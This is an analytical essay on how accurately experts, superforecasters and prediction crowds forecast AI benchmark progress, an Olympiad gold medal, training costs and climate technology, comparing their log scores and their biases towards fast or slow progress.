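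A belief that AI is overhyped lowers every forecast, but it doesn't help predict whether scores will rise faster on MATH or MMLU. If the belief was as common as McCluskey remembered, it would explain a uniform gap even if the experts had no special knowledge. One could then equally describe the gap as the superforecasters' lean towards slow progress, since a difference between two groups doesn't show which of them is unusual.

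### The same lean on other AI questions

The experts also expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did on questions unrelated to these benchmarks, as they would if they generally expected more of AI. The median date for an AI system to pass a Turing test, in which it must be mistaken for a person, was 2045 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. The experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. That is a gap of 2.3 in log-odds, nearly twice the average gap on the benchmarks.

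The experts also expected more spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. A leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, so the experts were again closer. The "experts" here include specialists in other fields, probably because too few AI specialists had answered. The higher forecast therefore did not come only from AI specialists, although they may have been responsible for most of it.

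Experts on other subjects also tended to give higher probabilities of disaster than superforecasters did. A reader of the institute's announcement quotes the full report's estimates of the probability of human extinction through nuclear war by 2100: 0.55% among nuclear experts and 0.074% among superforecasters, a gap of 2.0 in log-odds. For extinction through AI, the estimates were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, a gap of 2.1. The institute found that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear threats.

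These forecasts are about disasters, and someone can expect rapid technical progress without expecting a disaster. Still, they make it more likely that the experts differed from the superforecasters partly in temperament or in how they came to take part. Another reader suggested that specialists who volunteer to spend months arguing about the end of the world are likely to be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, whereas superforecasters enter tournaments routinely. Nobody has tested this. If it is right, the experts would lean toward higher forecasts of dramatic change on every subject.

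The AI experts disagreed widely. The five who best predicted other participants' answers gave a median probability of 3% to an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for AI experts in general and about 2% for superforecasters. Five people are too few for firm conclusions, but with such different views in a group of about 30, a handful of different volunteers could have noticeably changed the group's overall view.

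The forecasts for 2030 don't fit as well with the idea that the experts simply expected faster progress. According to the tournament's report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, there was "little or no separation between the groups" on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY for that year. If the experts had expected a constant, faster rate of progress, the difference between the groups should have grown between 2024 and 2030.

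A ceiling on the scores would explain this, because two groups that both expect a test to be nearly solved by 2030 will give similar forecasts for that year. The superforecasters would then have differed only in expecting the same high scores a few years later. That also fits the groups' much larger disagreement about artificial general intelligence in 2030, since a superforecaster could accept that machines would soon do well on all three tests and still doubt that high scores meant much. McCluskey, commenting on the same passage, suggested that much of the disagreement was over whether benchmark progress reflected more general intelligence or only optimisation for narrow tasks.

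## The forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025

XPT participants also forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both XPT groups had thought a gold medal by 2025 very unlikely, as had nearly everyone else who made a numerical forecast in 2021 and 2022. Some of those people also wrote down their reasons, so their reasoning can be checked as well as their numbers.

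### The result

Each country sends six students to the Olympiad, where they attempt six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory over two days. A complete solution earns 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and about 8% of contestants win gold. Unlike MATH, which is scored only on final answers, the Olympiad is graded on the whole argument, so a system that guesses the right answer earns few points.

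*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. It read the official questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' limit of 4.5 hours. Google had trained it further on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions. The Olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria as the students', but did not check the system or how Google had run it.

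OpenAI announced the same score, also for solving five problems, but TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* quotes Luong's complaint that nobody had marked OpenAI's answers under the official guidelines. This dispute doesn't affect how the forecasts are judged, because Google's result alone is enough to judge them.

A year earlier, two other Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. They worked in formal languages, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Experts first had to translate the questions into these languages, and the systems then ran for two to three days. Some companies still used formal languages in 2025. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the start-up Harmonic published formal proofs of five problems and ByteDance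 solved four, but their systems also needed days.

### The forecasts and their rules

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. In November 2021 they looked for something to bet on and chose the Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

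| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability of gold by 2025 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2.3% | −3.77 |
| Metaculus crowd | November 2021 | about 8% | −2.53, if the result counts |
| Christiano | November 2021, published February 2022 | 8% | −2.53 |
| XPT domain experts | June–October 2022 | 8.6% | −2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021, published February 2022 | 16% | −1.83 |

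The XPT question asked for a year, and with probabilities this low both groups' median years must have been later than 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute counts the July 2025 result as a gold medal.

The bet had more detailed rules. On Manifold, a play-money prediction site, a market on the bet followed Christiano's terms. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records some confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Yudkowsky had forecast that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for a system built before the contest. The market rose to 93% on the news of OpenAI's announcement, though one reader thought the announcement did not yet meet the standard. The market later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

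The result did not settle Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which requires an open-source system, because Google had not released its model's code or weights. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar condition in 2021 and excluded it from his forecast, calling it a foolish real-world obstacle. Christiano didn't care about it either. Another participant in their discussion guessed that most Metaculus users had overlooked the condition, in which case their 8% was a forecast about any AI system. If they had accounted for it and no open-source system qualified by the end of 2025, their log score would be −0.08, the best in the table, instead of −2.53.

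### How Metaculus moved

In November 2021, the median Metaculus forecast for an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal was 2039. The forecast barely changed after Minerva's jump on MATH in June 2022. This surprised a mathematician who read Steinhardt's first-year results, and he wondered whether too few people were updating their predictions.

The crowd may also have had a good reason to keep its forecast, since Minerva's score on MATH didn't show that it could write a complete proof. But the median moved a great deal over the next two years. By October 2024, after the silver-standard result, Metaculus users' median forecast was July 2026, with a 25% chance of gold before March 2025. They therefore put the chance of gold by July 2025 between 25% and 50%, even for an open-source system.

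By the 2025 contest, the public could already use models that did fairly well on such problems, which nobody could do in 2022. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* describes a test of existing models on the 2025 questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved a problem of medium difficulty and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones when it had four attempts.

### What the ratios are worth

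Each cell in the table below is the row forecaster's probability of the gold medal divided by the column forecaster's.

| | XPT superforecasters | Christiano, Metaculus | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Metaculus | 3.5 | | |
| XPT experts | 3.7 | 1.1 | |
| Yudkowsky | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The superforecasters did worst even though they forecast last. By October 2022 they had known about Minerva for months, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky did not know about it when they published their odds. The 2022 contest had also passed, leaving AI one fewer chance at a gold medal, but this explains little of the gap because 2022 had always been the least likely year for one.

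The experts' 8.6% may come from very few people. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar counts only five AI experts on one of the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive and nine on another. If nine also answered the Olympiad question and the institute averaged their probabilities, one expert at 50% and eight at 3.4% would produce the same figure. In that case, a single person could account for the experts' advantage over the superforecasters.

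Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit each side should get. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano first suggested that an observer who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought 1.05 times was more reasonable, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

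The commenter was right to be cautious. If Yudkowsky had also given 16%, and Christiano 8%, to eight other surprising events that then failed to happen, Yudkowsky's lead would have been erased. Erasing his lead over the superforecasters would have taken 13 such events, if they had given each one 2.3%. Even if 16% were the correct probability for every question, it would take about 67 independent questions for the expected evidence for Yudkowsky over Christiano to reach 10 to 1.

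If only one event is scored and it happens, whoever gave it the highest probability scores best. Someone who gave 90% to every dramatic prediction about AI would have scored −0.11 on this one, far better than anyone in the table. Other forecasts were also higher than Yudkowsky's. Soon after the Manifold market opened, one trader pushed its price down from 58% to 40%, and even 40% scores −0.92. But a price that one person can move that far is weak evidence of what a crowd believes. A commenter who gave 30%, which scores −1.20, said it was just an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought.

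The Olympiad bet covered an event that Yudkowsky considered more likely than Christiano did, so it could reward him for expecting more. Events that he considered *less* likely than Christiano did would have been a much better test of discrimination. Yudkowsky had named several, including the world economy doubling within four years and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. The two men tried to turn such disagreements into bets but found no clear ones that would resolve in time.

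Christiano made a second forecast that turned out well. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests, half of what he gave to gold. His rule for choosing the hardest problem usually picked problem 6, which in 2025 was the only problem that both Google's and OpenAI's systems missed. He also said in 2021 that an AI that won gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems. It was not obvious that gold was the more likely of the two, and one commenter thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem, as Christiano defined it. So Christiano showed some ability to judge which goal AI would reach first, even though he gave gold too low a probability. Yudkowsky gave no number for the hardest problem, so this forecast doesn't help to compare them.

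### The reasons behind the numbers

Yudkowsky's forecast was openly tentative. When another participant told him that Metaculus gave 8%, he thought the number was absurdly low and doubled it, adding that he would need to look into the question before saying how much higher to go. He had said he wouldn't be surprised by a run of shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023, followed by Olympiad gold in 2024. This was close to the real timetable, but he described it as a possibility, and he still put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 below 50%.

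Christiano put more work into his forecast. He started at 4%, based on his memories of the contest from 2008. He then went through ten recent Olympiads and asked how a very impressive automated theorem prover would have done on each. He judged that gold was unlikely at four of them, difficult but possible at another four and fairly plausible at two. Contestants could sometimes win gold by solving only four problems, and an AI would have four chances to get an easy set. He therefore doubled his estimate to 8%.

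He also thought that if Google DeepMind or OpenAI made a serious attempt, it could win an honourable mention and perhaps a bronze medal, and that the publicity would encourage a bigger effort to finish the job. He could imagine a team winning silver and trying again the next year just to say it had won gold. Google did more or less that in 2024 and 2025. This match is a better sign of his understanding than his 8% forecast, though it concerns the sequence of events and not the technology.

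In their published reasons, forecasters mostly cited formal theorem provers or specialised solvers as the relevant technology. Christiano wrote his post in response to OpenAI's work on formal mathematics, and believed that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. In the comments, a former jury member of another mathematics competition described a route to gold in more detail. He thought existing algebra software could probably solve most geometry problems once someone had translated them, which would often be worth 14 points. An AI would then need to solve the easiest combinatorics problem and one or two problems in algebra or number theory. He gave AI a more than 50% chance of being able to solve the easier combinatorics problems by 2024. Compared with Christiano, he thought winning gold was much more likely relative to solving the hardest problem.

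That plan resembles Google's 2024 entry, which had a separate system for geometry, more than its 2025 entry, a language model that wrote all its proofs in ordinary prose. It was reasonable to expect the formal route, because a language model can write a convincing argument that has a gap, whereas a proof assistant, the software that checks formal proofs, rejects any step that doesn't follow. But Harmonic's five formal proofs suggest that more than one method could have reached gold, at least without the students' time limit. A forecaster who considered only theorem provers would therefore have set the probability too low, even if he had judged them correctly.

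The published XPT arguments are more general. Hadshar lists two reasons to expect advanced AI sooner, which are impressive recent progress and the possibility that larger models would keep improving. Teams that expected it later argued that scaling might stop working, that training data might run out and that generalisation is hard. Each of these arguments would move the forecasts for MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad in the same direction. They could explain why the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, but none is about how an AI would learn to write an Olympiad proof.

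The clearest early description of how AI would reach gold came in a comment on the Manifold market after OpenAI published its work on reasoning models in September 2024, nearly two years after the XPT closed. The user wrote that language models apparently didn't need special training in mathematics to solve competition problems and only had to spend more time on the hard ones. This was only partly right about Google's winning system, which had special training as well as more time to work on problems.

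## Questions on which progress was slower than forecast

Progress on all four of the XPT's AI benchmarks was faster than either group had forecast, so the group that expected faster progress was likely to score better. Questions on which progress was slower than forecast allow a fairer comparison, because a group that merely tends to forecast fast progress should do worse on them, offsetting its advantage on the benchmarks.

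Progress was slower than forecast on only one question in the Hypermind contest, adversarial CIFAR-10, where the contestants' forecast was less than four points too high. The XPT also asked about climate technology, and both groups were much too optimistic about it.

### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

One question was about the price of green hydrogen, which is hydrogen made by splitting water with renewable electricity. Another was about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute gives each group's median forecast for 2024 and the result.

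| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Direct air capture, million tonnes of CO₂ a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both questions, as they had on the AI tests, but here it made them less accurate. Hydrogen cost 1.7 times as much as the superforecasters' median and 2.1 times as much as the experts'. For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median was about 32 times too high and the experts' about 60 times.

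Unlike a benchmark score, carbon capture has no ceiling just above the forecasts, so optimists can pay heavily for being wrong.

How much the experts' optimism lowered their scores depends on the width of their distributions, which can't be determined from the medians. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups' forecasts were bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.5 for hydrogen and a factor of 5 for carbon capture. The superforecasters' log score would then be higher by about 1.0 on hydrogen and 0.9 on carbon capture. Together, these two climate questions would have cancelled nearly half of the experts' total advantage of about 4.2 on the four AI tests, and narrower curves would have cancelled more.

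The climate results also count against the explanation that superforecasters forecast AI poorly because they habitually bet on things staying as they are. They forecast 32 times as much carbon capture as occurred, which they would not have done if they assumed that every new technology is overhyped. If superforecasters were sceptical about AI, as McCluskey remembered, they did not apply the same scepticism to climate technology.

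Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. No uniform shift could have corrected both errors, because raising all the forecasts enough to fit the AI benchmarks would have made the climate forecasts even worse.

### Are the climate experts the same people as the AI experts?

The experts who forecast hydrogen prices were probably not the ones who forecast MATH scores, so the hydrogen forecasts are probably not evidence that the AI experts expected fast progress in everything and were right about AI by luck. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that the tournament's analysts separated experts in a question's own subject from experts in other subjects and from generalists who study existential risk. The institute's accuracy comparison also counts experts only on questions within their own field.

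Both the climate specialists and the AI specialists expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, but the climate specialists were too optimistic and the AI specialists were not optimistic enough. People may choose a field partly because they think it has a future, and then hear more about its plans than about its cancelled projects. If so, knowing that someone is a specialist helps to predict that they will be more optimistic about their field than a superforecaster, but not whether that optimism will be right.

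This weakens the case for trusting experts in general to forecast how fast their own fields will progress. It is much weaker evidence about the AI experts in particular. They may have had good reasons to expect rapid AI progress, and a climate specialist's mistake doesn't make those reasons worse.

A better test would compare the same people's forecasts on both subjects. If the AI experts also expected cheaper hydrogen than the superforecasters did, they probably expected faster progress in general. If they agreed with the superforecasters about hydrogen, their higher forecasts for AI more likely reflected a judgement about AI. The tournament's full report breaks forecasts down by type of expert, so anyone could make this comparison, but the groups might be tiny, since only five or six AI experts answered some of the questions about AI itself.

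Two climate questions are also a very small sample. Both technologies need cheap, clean electricity and government support, so a single mistaken belief about climate policy could explain both misses, much as a single correct belief about the pace of AI could explain the experts' success on four AI tests. The XPT also has 2030 questions on both technologies and on the share of electricity from solar and wind, which will make the test a little larger.

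### Accuracy over all 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. On those questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which is the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve. The Forecasting Research Institute found that this gap was not statistically significant.

The experts' losses on other topics may have offset their gains on AI, producing the near-tie. The climate results are consistent with this, but the groups would also have nearly tied if most of the questions had barely separated them. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. If one group gives such an event a 1% chance and another gives it 2%, their log scores differ by only 0.01 when it doesn't happen. The experts' advantage on MATH alone was 0.83, so it would take about 80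 such questions to offset it. A scoring method that rescales each question would give more weight to questions on which the groups' scores barely differed.

The total also combines different people, since AI specialists made the expert forecasts on AI and climate specialists made those on climate. A strong performance by one group could therefore hide a weak one by the other. The near-tie doesn't show that the AI experts were only as good as the superforecasters at forecasting AI, or how well they would have done outside their subject.

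The institute also compared the participants with educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, at about the 3rd percentile. XPT participants therefore had some skill that most people lack. But many of the questions were about rare events, so part of that skill may be knowing that such events seldom happen, which doesn't help forecast a benchmark record.

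The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. That gain is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. For someone who only wanted accurate answers to these 38 questions, combining many people's forecasts mattered far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. But a median can't remove an error that nearly everybody shares, and the medians for hydrogen and carbon capture were still far from the results.

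The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various long-term risks. Worry and skill may be unconnected. The correlations could also be near zero if the participants most worried about AI expected the most change in general, because they would then have been more accurate on the benchmarks and less accurate on slower subjects.

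### Two simple rules that individuals failed to beat

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. There was weak evidence that their combined medians beat the no-change rule, but the medians did not beat the trend rule.

The no-change rule did well partly because so many questions were about quantities that changed slowly or events that never happened. Forecasting no change is the most extreme way to lean towards slow progress, and that lean was often right on these questions.

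A forecast of no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. The MATH record rose from 50.3% in July 2022 to 94.8% at the start of 2025, so a no-change forecast would have been 44.5 points too low, while the experts' median forecast of 80% was 14.8 points too low. The MMLU record rose from 67.5% to above 90%, so a no-change forecast would have been at least 22 points too low. For the Olympiad, a strict no-change forecast would have given an AI gold medal a 0% chance, and a 0% forecast for an event that happens has a log score of minus infinity.

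Extending the trend could have worked much better. At the 2.9 points a month that Steinhardt calculated in July 2022, the MATH record would have reached 100% around the end of 2023. A forecast of 100% for the start of 2025 would have been only 5.2 points too high, which is closer than the experts' median, and would have required no knowledge of mathematics or language models.

The result depends heavily on when the forecaster applies the rule, though. In August 2021 there was no upward trend on MATH to extend, so the rule would have done no better than forecasting no change. Almost all of the trend that Steinhardt measured a year later came from Minerva's single jump. (The institute's own trend rule may use a different period or method.)

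Trend extrapolation is still a more useful standard for judging discrimination than a no-change rule, which treats every subject alike. A trend rule predicts large gains where past gains were large and small gains elsewhere, so it can separate fast subjects from slow ones to some extent, using only public records. Experts who know which benchmarks are about to speed up or stall should be able to do better. Over all 38 questions, neither individuals nor medians did better than the trend rule, though its success on weapons and climate may have little to do with AI.

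### Forecasts of AI spending and computing power

XPT participants also forecast how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment, how cheap computing power would become and how efficiently researchers could train image classifiers. These questions come closest to testing lean within AI, because developers might have kept raising benchmark scores without spending much more, for example by finding better training methods.

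The most expensive training run by the end of 2024 also cost more than the median forecasts of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. By October 2024, Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* had resolved at $178 million for one of its years. Since the record can't fall, the figure for the end of 2024 was at least that high, or about five times the superforecasters' median and three times the experts'. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was only $70 million.

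The experts' forecasts started much higher and fell after the group discussions, while the superforecasters' forecasts rose slightly. The discussions brought the groups closer together but moved the experts further from the actual result.

According to Hadshar, participants had several reasons for expecting low spending. Some teams thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years and that large technology companies were cutting back. Others thought cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth of models. One team argued that there was too little text to train much bigger models well, and expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla. Another suggested that the recent spending had been researchers showing off.

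These arguments had some basis. One team pointed out that if costs had followed the older trend, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, so a forecast that extended that trend would have been far too high. Chinchilla had also shown that a smaller model with more training data could outperform larger ones, so a forecaster could have accepted the argument about scarce text and still expected high benchmark scores with modest spending. That forecaster would have been trying to discriminate between the two kinds of question, but would have been wrong about the spending.

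Spending on training runs, unlike a benchmark score, has no ceiling at 100%, so forecasts of it could be too optimistic. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model estimated when there would be enough computing power for AI that transforms the economy, forecast a training run costing $1 billion by 2025. That is more than five times the lower bound of $178 million for 2024, though her date was later and the actual 2024 figure may be higher. In 2022 she said a downturn among technology companies had made a billion-dollar run by 2025 a little less likely.

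The superforecasters expected a dollar to buy about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations in 2024. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of what a dollar bought was already above their 90% range. This was partly because some participants, as Hadshar reports, relied on outdated figures and unknowingly forecast prices higher than people were already paying. The comparison is only approximate, because the tournament used a chip's retail price at release, and large companies pay less.

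The answer to the question on training efficiency depended on a table OpenAI had published of how much less computation researchers needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By May 2019 the reduction was a factor of 44. One team calculated that the same pace would give a factor of 382 by the end of 2024. But participants noticed that the table was rarely updated and that nobody seemed to be submitting new entries. If the table had stayed as it was, a strict reading would have given an answer of 44, and every forecast of further progress would have been too high, however much efficiency had really improved.

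Here too the experts expected somewhat faster progress. Their forecasts for 2024 to 2030 imply that efficiency will grow by 41% to 70% a year, compared with 23% to 58% for the superforecasters. Epoch's estimates for language and vision algorithms were generally higher than both groups' forecasts.

These results don't show that the AI experts had special knowledge. Only 14 to 21 experts answered these questions, five or six of them AI specialists, compared with 31 or 32 superforecasters. More importantly, spending grew and computing prices fell faster than forecast, so a tendency to predict fast change helped again. These questions don't test whether the experts would have recognised an area of AI where progress was about to be slower than expected.

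### The Metaculus AI tournament

In the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, progress was slower than forecast in some parts of AI, or at least of the activity around it. The tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers.

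For each question, Prieto found the percentile at which the result fell in the crowd's final distribution. Where a lower number meant faster progress, he reversed the scale so that a high percentile always meant progress was faster than forecast. He did this for perplexity, for example, which measures how poorly a language model predicts text. If a crowd has no bias and its distributions are well calibrated, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

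The crowd's errors went in different directions on the four kinds of question. Averaged over all 69 questions, the crowd seemed neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, and a statistical test found no significant departure from an even spread.

| Kind of question | Examples | The crowd's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on text and image tests | Too low |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of graphics chips; total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers | Too high |
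| Publications | Number of new preprints in a branch of machine learning | Too high |
| Economics | Market value of technology companies; their weight in the S&P 500 share index | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

The difference between benchmarks and the other kinds of question was statistically significant, although less clearly for economics. Prieto warns that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results.

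The crowd's average error was near zero, but the error varied systematically with the kind of question. A group that differed from the crowd only in expecting faster progress on every question would have forecast benchmarks better, but computing power and publications worse. To do better on all of them, a group would have had to know that benchmark scores would outpace the other indicators.

This is a coarser kind of discrimination than predicting whether MATH or MMLU will improve faster. The crowd could have ranked the benchmarks perfectly and still underestimated progress on all of them. Prieto looked for a common cause of the ten biggest misses and found none. The misses included questions on computing power and economics as well as text and image benchmarks.

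The results fit a simple account in which AI systems improved surprisingly quickly on well-defined tests, while investment, research activity and economic effects lagged behind. Prieto doubts this account. Most of the world's top supercomputers run scientific simulations instead of training AI, and some have no graphics chips. The number of preprints over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Forecasters whose forecasts were too high on such questions did not necessarily expect too much of AI. Most of the questions also resolved before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

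Superforecasters in the XPT underestimated how cheap computing power would become, while the Metaculus crowd had overestimated progress on computing. Both findings can be right, because the two tournaments used different measures and dates. But they make it hard to treat computing power as a subject where progress is reliably slower than forecast, and so to use it to check whether a group tends to predict too much or too little progress.

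When the crowd's forecast was too optimistic, the result fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-calibrated distributions, only one in five of the results below the median would fall below the 10th percentile. So the crowd either gave too little probability to slow progress or set its medians much too high on a few questions. Prieto didn't think a slightly different date would have fixed these misses.

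Overall, about 70% of the crowd's forecasts did better than a flat distribution, which treats every result in the range as equally likely. Accuracy did not improve with more forecasters, at least between about 25 and 100 per question, and it was no worse on questions with longer horizons. Low participation and long horizons are therefore less likely explanations for the crowd's poor performance.

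Metaculus had put a smaller set of AI questions to a mix of its best forecasters and AI safety experts in late 2019 and early 2020. On the 11 numerical questions, their average log score was 1.77, against 0.70 for the crowd in the later tournament. Prieto found no sign of bias in either direction. Because the questions were few and differed from those in the tournament, the higher score may reflect easier questions as much as better forecasters.

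He also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected *more* progress than occurred. The Hypermind contest opened a month later, and anyone guided by that record would have lowered their forecasts for MATH and MMLU, making them even less accurate.

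## Whether the ranking held in forecasts made after 2024

If the XPT's experts beat its superforecasters on AI because they understood the subject better, they should also do better on new questions. But if they won only because they expected faster progress, their advantage may not last, since other groups can raise their forecasts once everyone has seen how far the earlier ones fell short. The difference in expectations may then shrink or reverse. Steinhardt, for instance, expected slower progress than the Hypermind contestants in 2021 and faster progress than they did a year later.

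Two later projects allow only a partial check, because neither repeated the XPT's questions with the same people. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed its followers at the end of 2024 about 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of experts and superforecasters since mid-2025.

### The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Every question was optional. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its account on X.

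Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest, reports that 73% of respondents claimed some experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The respondents were not a cross-section of AI researchers, and they were probably among the people least likely to underestimate AI.

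In five questions, forecasters predicted the best benchmark score by the end of 2025. One used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems made by the testing organisation METR. A RE-Bench score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. Scores for the other four questions are percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
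| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The errors now went in both directions. The median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench and 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, but 7.1 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. It was almost exactly right on the other two benchmarks.

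Forecasts of the four percentage scores can be roughly compared with those from the 2021 Hypermind contest, which were also made about a year ahead. The average shift needed to correct the forecasts fell from 0.58 to 0.27 in log-odds, and the mean squared error fell from 1.00 to 0.42. The square of the average shift made up 17% of the mean squared error, compared with 34% in 2021.

However, most of that improvement disappears if MATH is left out of the 2021 figures. The other three Hypermind forecasts were better than the forecasts for 2025, needing an average shift of only 0.13, with a mean squared error of 0.08. Two of those three were for vision benchmarks on which scores changed little, which made them easier to forecast. The later survey had no miss as large as the 2021 miss on MATH, but its typical miss was not small.

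### How o3 changed the forecasts

The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly because of lucky timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, up from a record of 2%. AI Digest notes that this score already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, and their median was too high. The median of all the answers was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%.

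If the survey had closed before the announcement, the FrontierMath forecast would have been another large underestimate. With a median of 20%, for example, it would have needed a shift of 1.0, and the average over the four tests would have been 0.51, not much below the 2021 figure. Much of the correction to the forecasts came from one published result, as it did with Minerva in 2022.

The starting scores also make it hard to say whether respondents could tell which benchmarks would see fast gains and which slow ones. Measured from the scores when the survey opened, they expected gains of 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, 27 on Cybench, 35.5 on OSWorld and 38 on FrontierMath. The actual gains were about 26, 47, 48 and 39. By this measure, respondents showed no ability to tell them apart, because the variance of their errors was 110, whereas predicting the same gain on every benchmark would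 have given 79.

Respondents' forecasts look much better when measured from the records reported after o3, which were 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Predicting equal gains from those scores would have given a variance of 307. Respondents' forecasts also correctly implied that OSWorld would gain most and Cybench second most. AI Digest later decided not to count o3's score on SWE-bench Verified because the model had five attempts at each problem. Starting instead from the 62% that other systems had reached makes the respondents' advantage smaller but doesn't remove it. A fair test would score the two sets of answers separately, each starting from the records its respondents knew.

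### Reasons for the misses

Few respondents explained their forecasts, but some of the reasons they gave were specific to particular tests. On Cybench, many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. This was a serious attempt to distinguish Cybench from other tests, but it made the forecasts worse. Others ignored the trend in past scores and said only that the test seemed hard.

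The forecasters also had an outdated record. The survey materials gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, which AI Digest didn't know at the time. This 10-point error in the starting score is half the size of the 20-point miss.

Respondents argued that companies trained their models specifically to do well on SWE-bench Verified, and that once benchmark scores start rising, they usually climb quickly to the ceiling, which respondents put at about 90%. Epoch AI agrees with most of this reasoning and finds it slightly puzzling that the record stopped at 80.9%. But it also found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single system scoring 88% would have had to solve more than all of them combined.

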